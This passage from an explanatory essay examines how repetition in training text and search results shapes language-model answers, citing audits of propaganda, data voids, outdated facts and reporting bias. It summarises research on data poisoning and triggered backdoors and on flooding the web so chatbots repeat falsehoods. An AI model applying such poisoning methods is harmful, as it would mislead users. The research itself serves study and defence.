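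Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. On a companion site, Waight and colleagues report repeating three of the studies with models that were new when the paper came out. The newer models still answered more favourably in Chinese and completed the state phrases much more often than the older ones. The site's *Cross-National Audit* page reports the same relation with press freedom across the 37 countries.

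The gap between languages can also understate a government's influence. *Cross-Model Audit* points out that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows only a small gap because it favours China's government in both languages. Its developer must follow Chinese regulations, so the model's answers may reflect the company's deliberate choices as well as the training text.

### A favourable answer is not necessarily false

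The judges in these studies decided which of two answers reflected better on a country or its leaders, but did not check whether either was true. An answer can become more favourable without saying anything false, by mentioning a real rise in incomes or leaving out a real abuse. English is not a neutral standard either, since English-language writers may be too critical of some governments. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Spanish as the comparison language, but this shows only that the pattern doesn't depend on English.

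The studies therefore show that a publisher can influence a model's tone by supplying a lot of text, but they don't measure how often this makes the model wrong. The answer about autocracy comes closest to a factual error, though whether it is one depends partly on how one defines democracy.

Institutions with better motives can also influence models' answers. In a small additional study, Waight and colleagues looked at vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries and found signs that public health text has this effect. If a model learns a country's correct schedule because health agencies repeat it, repetition makes the model more accurate.

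Li and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy with questions about 251 disputed territories. They let four models look up articles before answering, as many chatbots now do by searching the web. State media articles made the English answers agree less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 comparisons and more in two. Wikipedia articles increased agreement in seven of eight. But using Wikipedia as the standard favours answers based on Wikipedia, and there is often no plain fact about which country a disputed territory belongs to.

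### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that spread claims about the war in Ukraine and other subjects. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) investigated it for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that it targets chatbots more than human readers. They found that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

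According to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested 15 false claims and collected 450 answers. The chatbots debunked the claim in 48% of answers and gave no real answer in 18%. NewsGuard tested each claim with an innocent question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to get the chatbot to spread it. The overall figures therefore cover both ordinary questions and attempts at misuse.

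The 33% is also less striking beside NewsGuard's results for other subjects. In its *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in the news 31% of the time. If millions of articles had given the Pravda network's claims an advantage, we would expect a bigger difference. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different claims, but it suggests that much of the 33% reflects how chatbots handled false claims in general.

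*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a second audit, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reached a very different result. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, putting each question to each chatbot eight times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

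All 34 of those answers came from narrow questions about details that reputable news outlets had hardly covered. No chatbot cited the network in reply to the three questions, out of 13, about well-known claims that many outlets had debunked. The researchers conclude that the network succeeds where reliable text is missing. They see little evidence of successful "grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots repeat them.

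The figures suggest that volume alone doesn't beat good coverage. However, grooming and data voids can both be part of the explanation. A publisher can invent a story that no newspaper has any reason to cover, and then nearly all the text about it comes from that publisher. If the network's campaign worked only on such subjects, the audit would find this same pattern. Its researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately. The audit's evidence is also more limited than 416 answers would suggest, since they come from only 13 questions and almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

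Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, gives further evidence that the number of articles is not decisive. He examined 300 answers from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine, and 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state. Only two links went to the Pravda network, despite its enormous output. The wording of the question mattered more. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, compared with 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

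### Recent results on data voids

Two audits from 2026 show that language models still repeat propaganda. In one, the think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them.

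*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, deals only with subjects that mainstream news had barely covered. GDI examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. About 70% of both models' answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
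|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda claims, both well known and obscure | 5% |
| InternetUA, on Demos | Claims by one propaganda organisation | about 17% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | about 70% |

These percentages don't show a trend over time, because the audits used different questions and different definitions of failure. GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones, and chose subjects on which it expected chatbots to do badly. But its result is hard to attribute to weak models, since both models it tested are much newer than those in the 2025 audits. More capable models can still fail when they have no better sources to read.

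When a chatbot searches the web, the effect of repeating a claim often depends on how many pages exist on the subject, not on how much the model learned about it in training. The museum's 50 pages would have little effect on a search about a famous chemist, but they could fill the results for an obscure one.

### From web archive to training text

None of these audits shows whether the Pravda network has affected training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it by searching. The company can prevent this by excluding the site from searches, but that doesn't help if the model has already learned the site's claims in training.

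DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that many training corpora draw on. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), counts about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of the archive, which holds about 2 billion pages, they would make up only one page in 50,000. The share would be far higher among pages about a particular Russian claim, but DFRLab did not measure that.

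Developers also filter the archive's text before using it, so a page there may never reach a model. DFRLab tested whether articles had reached Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, by giving it the first sentence of an article to continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The article made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine and appeared in the archive at least 17 times. But in the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, the site of another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

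DFRLab could not run a proper test for the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training text ends in December 2023. The evidence shows that the network's articles are available to developers who don't filter them out, but it doesn't establish DFRLab's claim that they will almost certainly skew future models. Even the RT result shows only that the model could continue the article, and DFRLab doesn't report what the model says when someone asks whether the laboratories existed.

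### How many false documents does it take?

Many discussions of such campaigns cite research on hidden triggers. DFRLab, for example, mentions a study from October 2025 in which Anthropic worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. In that study, a small and roughly fixed number of documents could implant an unwanted behaviour in models of different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on much more text. The behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

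This doesn't show that the same number of documents could overturn a well-documented fact. A trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so a model learns the same behaviour from almost every passage that contains it, even if more ordinary text is added to the corpus. But a false claim about the capital of France is contradicted by every passage that says Paris. If 300 documents named Marseille and 10,000 named Paris, the false ones would make up less than 3% of the text on that question, and a model that fitted those proportions would still strongly favour Paris.

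The experiments on triggers are more relevant to data voids. If 300 documents make a false claim and no others mention the subject, the false claim has no competition either.

### Replacing a known fact

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how much false text it takes to change an answer that a model already gets right. They chose 52 simple facts, such as "the cheetah is the fastest land animal", and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as the tiger. They wrote many versions of both in the style of news stories, forum posts and academic papers. Then they further trained small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mixtures with different shares of false statements.

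| Share of false statements in the added text | Answers that gave the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers did not clearly match either alternative. Assuming a figure of 30% and leaving those answers out, the falsehood accounts for about 10% of clear answers when it makes up 10% of the added text, and about 43% when it makes up half. The models seem to have followed the proportions fairly closely, much as one would expect from the earlier example of Lyon and Dijon.

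These shares refer only to the added text. The models had presumably learned most of the 52 facts from plenty of correct text before the experiment, but this gave them limited protection once the new text contradicted it. Concrete, common facts even shifted more than specialised ones. A well-known fact is therefore safest when correct statements keep appearing alongside the false ones. If a developer updates a model with recent text in which a false claim dominates, the older text may not preserve the right answer.

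Models also tended to keep the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly. When all the added statements were false, many answers changed after about 1,000 training steps. Someone who checked the model only before that point could wrongly conclude that the false text had no effect. Churina and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters, and no one would train a commercial model on a mixture of only 52 facts and their opposites. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the proportion of false statements matters than of the danger to a particular chatbot.

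### When the answer changes but the decision doesn't

A model can learn to state a falsehood without using it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matching control models on the same text with the true capitals. The models trained on the false statements assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 96% to 100% of cases.

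They then used the models in a guessing game. Eight cards each name a city, and the true and false capitals are among them. The model never sees all eight cards together. It answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Picks it in the game after true training | Picks it in the game after false training |
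|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Across all eight models, training on false statements raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The training evidently changed how the models completed a familiar sentence much more than how they answered other questions about the same fact.

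The game exaggerates this contrast because its rule corrects mistakes. The false capital usually wins only if at least three of the four answers that separate it from the true one are wrong. On a single such question, the smallest model favoured the answer that fits the false capital 42% of the time after false training and about 28% after true training. That effect is larger than most of the game results suggest, although 42% is still far from 100%.

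False training also caused other mistakes. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. In the remaining cases it ended up with a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one, probably because some of its answers fitted Paris and others fitted Berlin. Counting only how often a model repeats the planted claim would miss these mistakes.

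Later training on correct statements restored the direct answers but not always the decisions. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on data in which false statements about capitals had replaced the true ones. After further training on the true capitals, the model preferred them in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking a card at random. A model that had never been trained on the false statements won 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the model won 82.7% of games after correction. This mixed case is closer to most of the web, where false claims rarely replace all the true ones.

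### Arson arrests in Australia

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text. The posts made up only 1.76% of the training text. Models trained on the false posts described arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three after training on the corrected posts and one after the unrelated text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson.

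This effect is much larger than the one Churina and colleagues found when 10% of their text was false. This is probably because the other 98% of the training text contained little about the arrests, so almost everything the model read on that question was false. The effect depends on the claim's share of the text on the same question, which can be close to 100% even if its share of the whole corpus is tiny.

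The models learned the story better than the number. Only seven of the 15 answers that repeated the false story gave the figure of 183, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of them. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined either number with either description. When the passages described "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, models still asserted such arrests in 58% of answers. Models never did so after passages about charges, even when those passages gave the wrong number.

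## What happens when the facts change but the old text remains?

A corpus also contains claims that were true when written but are now false, unlike the posts about arson arrests, which were false from the start. For example, a 1910 guidebook could correctly call Istanbul the capital of Turkey (then a common name for the Ottoman Empire), but the same sentence would be wrong if someone wrote it today. A simple count of claims would include both sentences without distinguishing the correct one from the error.

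Distrusting careless writers and ignoring copies can protect readers from false claims, but it doesn't work well against claims that used to be true. Careful writers working independently called Istanbul the capital in 1910, and they were right at the time. A page written before a change would read the same whether or not the change came later, so it is no evidence of whether the fact has changed since, and neither are a thousand such pages together. One reliable page from after the change is better evidence than all of them.

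### How long the old claim keeps its lead

Suppose writers state who runs a company 100 times a year for ten years. The company then replaces its chief executive, and writers name his successor 150 times a year. Even if nobody names the old executive again, his successor needs about 6.7 years (1,000 ÷ 150) to match his 1,000 statements. Three years after the change, she has only 450 of the 1,450 statements (31%), although every statement from those three years is correct. A model that fitted these proportions and always gave its most probable answer would give the wrong name for more than six years.

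People often keep repeating an old claim because they haven't heard about the change or are copying an old page. If the old claim starts with 1,000 more mentions than the new one, the new one gains 150 mentions a year, and people repeat the old one *c* times a year, the two will have equal counts after 1,000 ÷ (150 − *c*) years.

Forgetting gives people some protection against outdated facts. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, studied how words recur in newspaper headlines, in speech to children and in Anderson's email. A word was more likely to appear on a given day if it had appeared often before, and less likely the longer it had been absent. People's recall improves with practice and declines with delay in much the same way. They concluded that memory follows the statistics of the environment, so that the information a person is most likely to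 need is the easiest to recall. When a fact changes, the version a person is most likely to need is usually the current one.

To see how much forgetting helps, suppose each statement leaves a memory trace that weakens with the square root of its age. A four-year-old trace then counts half as much as a one-year-old one. The table compares this kind of memory with a corpus where every statement counts equally.

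| Repetitions of the old claim per year after the change | Years to draw level, equal weights | Years to draw level, fading traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 8 |

Training gives a page from 2015 as much weight as one from 2025, unless developers change how often it appears in training. But many pages mention dates, so a model can learn that one name goes with 2015 and another with 2025. It may have learned both answers, and which one it gives can depend on whether the question mentions a date.

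### Knowledge older than the stated cutoff

Developers usually state a cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared this with the *effective cutoff*, the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a particular source. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's versions were most probable under each model.

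The RedPajama models were trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they most closely matched versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in their corpus were pre-2023 versions. New crawls of the web pick up many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences, such as extra spaces.

Models trained on another corpus, the Pile, closely matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which the corpus's makers had deliberately included three times. Models trained after developers removed the duplicates best matched an earlier version. Removing duplicates usually makes a claim's frequency better evidence of its truth, but here it removed the extra weight given to the newer text.

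In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of events instead of article versions. They asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find dates when the scores dropped. Newer models have since replaced the four shown in the table.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
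| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | None |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first drop and to 0.05 at the second. Its refusals rose from 29% to 47% at the first drop, so part of that decline may come from refusing questions it could have answered. Writers also keep mentioning an event for years after it happens, so a model should be less accurate about recent events even if its developers collected equal amounts of text from every period.

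*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The stated date is therefore only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and it can be too early or too late.

### Has the model missed the change?

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the new one, or it may have learned both and favour the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using 8,746 changes of heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. They tested four small open models that had not been trained as chatbots. The models gave the earlier office-holder a higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases, which is close to chance.

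Hossain and colleagues then looked only at cases where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model favoured the older name when the question had no date but the newer name when it had one. Putting a date before the question led the model to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. A high figure is unsurprising, because they had selected cases where a date made a difference. They suggest that models may favour the older names because those names appeared more often in training, but they didn't count the names in the training text.

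*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found a much stronger preference for old answers in large recent models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed thousands of addresses. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models to name the current province of wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name.

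At least 20 of the models had learned of the reform, meaning that they gave the new province for at least half of the wards when the question mentioned it. When the question did not mention it, 14 of the 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52%. With "as of" and a recent month added to the question, six models named the new province alone in every answer, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still named the old province alone in 54%.

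The questions used old addresses, which may have led models to answer according to the old map. Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names. For new names that had existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave the old province 82% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave the old province alone at most 1% of the time. The old addresses seem to explain Claude's outdated answers but not DeepSeek's.

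Where the date appeared also mattered. Phan and Nguyen tested 12 models with reasoning switched off and the date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the question contained the date and the models could reason first, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

However, dates also led two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to put wards in neighbouring provinces when the wards' province had not changed. Their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. The large amount of older text about the provinces is a plausible explanation for the results, but Phan and Nguyen can't confirm it because they did not measure the training text.

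### Medical advice

Medical guidelines are useful for testing this because their publishers date each version and often state what has changed. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about 721 differences between older and newer guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

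| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either of the two other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 25% | 14% |

When GPT-5 was wrong, it usually chose the outdated advice, which it picked about ten times as often as each of the other wrong answers. When errors concentrate on one answer like this, a frequent claim can be misleading. But outdated advice may also look more plausible than an invented alternative, even to someone who has never read the old guideline.

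Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp fall at a model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in training text, which fits the example of the chief executive. But when they asked what the earlier guidelines had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current advice. If models always favored older text, they should have done well on those questions. Some of the "current" guidelines date from as early as 2008, so the newer advice may have had time to become more common in training text than the older advice.

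*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research and updates its conclusions. The verdict on each question had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update concluded that they may help a little. The models had to answer each question with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

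The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of answers. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would give the outdated one a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the models had memorised old conclusions.

Vladika and colleagues also searched Dolma, the open corpus used to train the OLMo 2 model, for the reviews' titles. The counts fell almost steadily from earlier reviews to later ones. They measure older text's advantage in frequency more directly than the models' answers do. But a title search can't always distinguish two versions of a review, because an update often keeps the original title.

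### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers when they find serious errors or misconduct. Unlike an expired claim, a retracted finding may have been wrong from the start, but readers had reason to trust it until the retraction. It creates a similar problem for a corpus because the paper remains and any correction appears elsewhere.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, roughly one in three, were in peS2o, a collection of academic papers used for training. Of 145 that were checked, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus. In a separate sample of about 400 retracted papers, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, so the number of texts that mention a withdrawn result can keep growing.

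Language models often fail to recognise that a paper has been retracted, even when it attracted a lot of attention online. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 such papers, without web access. GPT-OSS-120B correctly described 18% as retracted, compared with 16% for Gemma 3 27B and 12% for DeepSeek R1. The models hardly ever described valid papers as retracted.

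In some answers, the models explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have been checking the text instead of recalling what they had learned. But all three models recognised the same 14 retractions, compared with an expected 0.5 if their answers had been unrelated. They had probably learned about the few cases that many writers discussed.

Tools that search the literature do not necessarily do better, because they may not check whether the papers they find have been retracted. *MIT Technology Review* asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of its 2025 report in the AI Incident Database. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, and none mentioned a retraction. After Consensus added retraction data to its search engine, it cited only five of the papers.

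*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* describes a later test of nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. A tool handled a paper correctly only if it passed all five tasks for that paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling eight papers correctly. Three tools marketed for scientific work, including Consensus, handled none correctly. The standard was strict and the sample was small.

### How far search repairs the problem

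Search helps a lot with questions about recent events. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 difficult questions whose answers change. With search, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. The most common reason these systems failed was that other pages misled them even though they had all the evidence they needed.

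Hu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of pages to find out which kinds misled it.

| Pages supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only pages with the right answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and newer pages about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With fabricated pages and redated old pages as well | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

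Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy by only about six percentage points, because the model could usually pick the most recent page. Relying on recency fails when a newer page contains the answer to a different question, such as who holds a national record when the user asked about the world record, or when a site puts a new date on an old article. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

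Dates on documents helped less in Phan and Nguyen's study, which gave models one passage from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, and stating each passage's date improved their results by at most four percentage points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. These models were also larger or came from other companies, so knowing about the reform may not be the only reason they did better.

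Guan and colleagues tested how two search tools affected the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current medical guidelines. The effects ranged from a 3-point drop to a 6-point gain. In one failure, a model retrieved the right guideline along with other pages that conflicted with it.

Models still make some errors when they receive the right text directly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, recognised the change in 98% of cases but included every important part of it in only 78%. Most of this gap probably comes from omissions rather than old advice. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, included the whole change in only 59% of its answers but kept outdated content in just 6%.

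Search also takes time and money, so it helps to know which answers need checking. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the activations of six models could detect facts that had changed since training, even when a model confidently gave the old answer. Using the probe to decide when to search caught more outdated answers than other methods with the same number of searches. A model can't have read about a change that happened after its training text ended, so the probe may partly detect the kinds of fact that change often, such as who holds an office.

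### Changes that nobody announces

Models learned the main change in the Vietnamese reform much better than its details, though the reform's official date and heavy news coverage should have made it easy to learn. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could give the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards, but the new ward name for at most 4% of those renamed. Far more articles would have reported the new provinces than listed any particular ward.

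Small revisions to existing advice also seem harder for models than new advice. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in about 11% of cases where a guideline had changed only the strength of a recommendation, and in a similar share where it had extended a recommendation to more patients. The figure was 3% for completely new recommendations. An answer can name the right drug and look current but still give the old strength of recommendation or the old age limit.

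Slow changes with no announcement are probably even harder, though these studies mostly leave them out because researchers need a dated change to test. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's question about San Diego and San Antonio is an example. San Antonio became the larger city gradually, so there was no single event for every newspaper to report. Pages that call San Diego larger stay online, and few people go back to correct them. Test answers go out of date too. Of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in the answer keys of existing tests, 76% were answers that had changed since they were written.

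When no newer page exists, the best guide to whether an old claim is still true is how often that kind of fact changes. If 5% of such facts change each year, a claim that was correct ten years ago has about a 60% chance of still being correct. If 20% change each year, the chance is about 11%. These figures are the same whether one page or 1,000 pages made the claim ten years ago.

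## What happens when writers mention some things far more than others?

Readers who judge how often something happens by how often a newspaper reports it can get a false picture of the world, even if every statement in the newspaper is true and up to date. The earlier example of stomach cancer and homicide shows this.

The number of reports equals the number of events times the number of reports per event, which varies enormously. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, summarise research by Calvin Isch on 823,406 articles from major US news outlets between 1999 and 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. A reader who saw equal numbers of articles about the two should therefore infer that heart disease caused about 11,600 times as many deaths as terrorism.

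Uneven coverage does much less harm to judgements of whether a single report is true than to estimates of how common something is. A report of a murder is no less reliable because newspapers cover most murders and hardly any strokes. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes Knext, a program that collected general statements from books, news and web pages. It found 327 statements that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so the more frequent claim was the true one. In the same texts it found 934,721 statements that a person may have eyes, but only 1,568 that a person may have a spleen. Both statements are true, but the counts are useless for estimating how many people have spleens.

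### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. They told one group, 39 people after exclusions, that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 a year. They also counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975. The estimates in the table are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

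| Cause | Deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stomach cancer | 95,120 | 4,878 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

People underestimated deaths from both homicide and stomach cancer, but they thought homicide killed far more people than stomach cancer, when it killed far fewer. Part of this error comes from a general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues allowed for that tendency by fitting a curve to all the estimates. The estimate for homicide was 2.1 times what the curve predicted for a cause that common, and for stomach cancer it was 0.43 times.

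The stomach cancer figure may be misleading. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this cause "cancer of the digestive system" when they discuss the newspaper counts, and later studies used that label with their participants. If the official figure covers all such cancers, people who thought only of stomach cancer would have given too low an estimate even if they knew the true number of stomach cancer deaths.

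Warning people about these errors didn't help. In one study, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people earlier estimates that were badly wrong and asked them to do better. They told 29 participants that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgements. This group improved on 53.8% of the estimates, compared with 52.4% for a group given no explanation.

### Do people repeat the media's errors?

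Many psychologists took these results as evidence for the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman had proposed a few years earlier in *Availability* (1973). People who use this heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If most of their examples come from newspapers, their judgements should be distorted in the same ways as the coverage.

Later evidence casts doubt on that part of the account. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same causes of death. In all three countries, the media overreported dramatic causes such as homicide and underreported undramatic ones such as diabetes. But people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the 1978 data. Across the three studies, the results were about seven times as likely if drama had no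 effect on people's errors as if it had one.

The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates better than media coverage did. It also matched the true ranking slightly better. People therefore seem to give less weight to examples from the news, much as they ignored a city's fame when they knew of another reason for it. Pachur compared only rankings, so the analysis could miss errors in how much more common one cause is than another, and there were only three studies. Still, it is good evidence that biased news doesn't automatically produce biased estimates.

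News coverage is still uneven. According to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the US deaths from 15 major causes in 2023 but received 7% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The three outlets' coverage was much more similar to one another's than to the death statistics, so reading all three would do little to correct a reader's impression of what people die from.

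The largest ratios are exaggerated. Acisu (2025) explains in the methods document, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, that the comparison counted articles on a subject rather than reported deaths. It included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts but only the 16 terrorism deaths in the United States. The search for homicide also included words such as "assault" and "shooting", which appear in many stories where nobody died. These choices can't plausibly explain the neglect of heart disease, since articles about preventing it counted too. Acisu found similar results for a collection of more than 200 US news sources.

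### What people don't bother to write

Newspapers are an extreme case of what Gordon and Van Durme call *reporting bias*, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The two researchers looked up words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| More frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
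| inhaled | 984,613 | exhaled | 168,985 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash | 603,933 | motorcycle crash | 269,158 |

Anyone who has inhaled has almost certainly exhaled, yet "inhaled" appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled". Most races have more losers than winners. In 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes. The last row also includes phrases with "accident".

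Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that people write about what interests them and leave out what their readers already know. Leaving out the obvious follows from another of Paul Grice's principles of conversation, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, writers rarely mention that a man has two legs. So even when speakers are truthful, what they say is not a fair sample of what is true.

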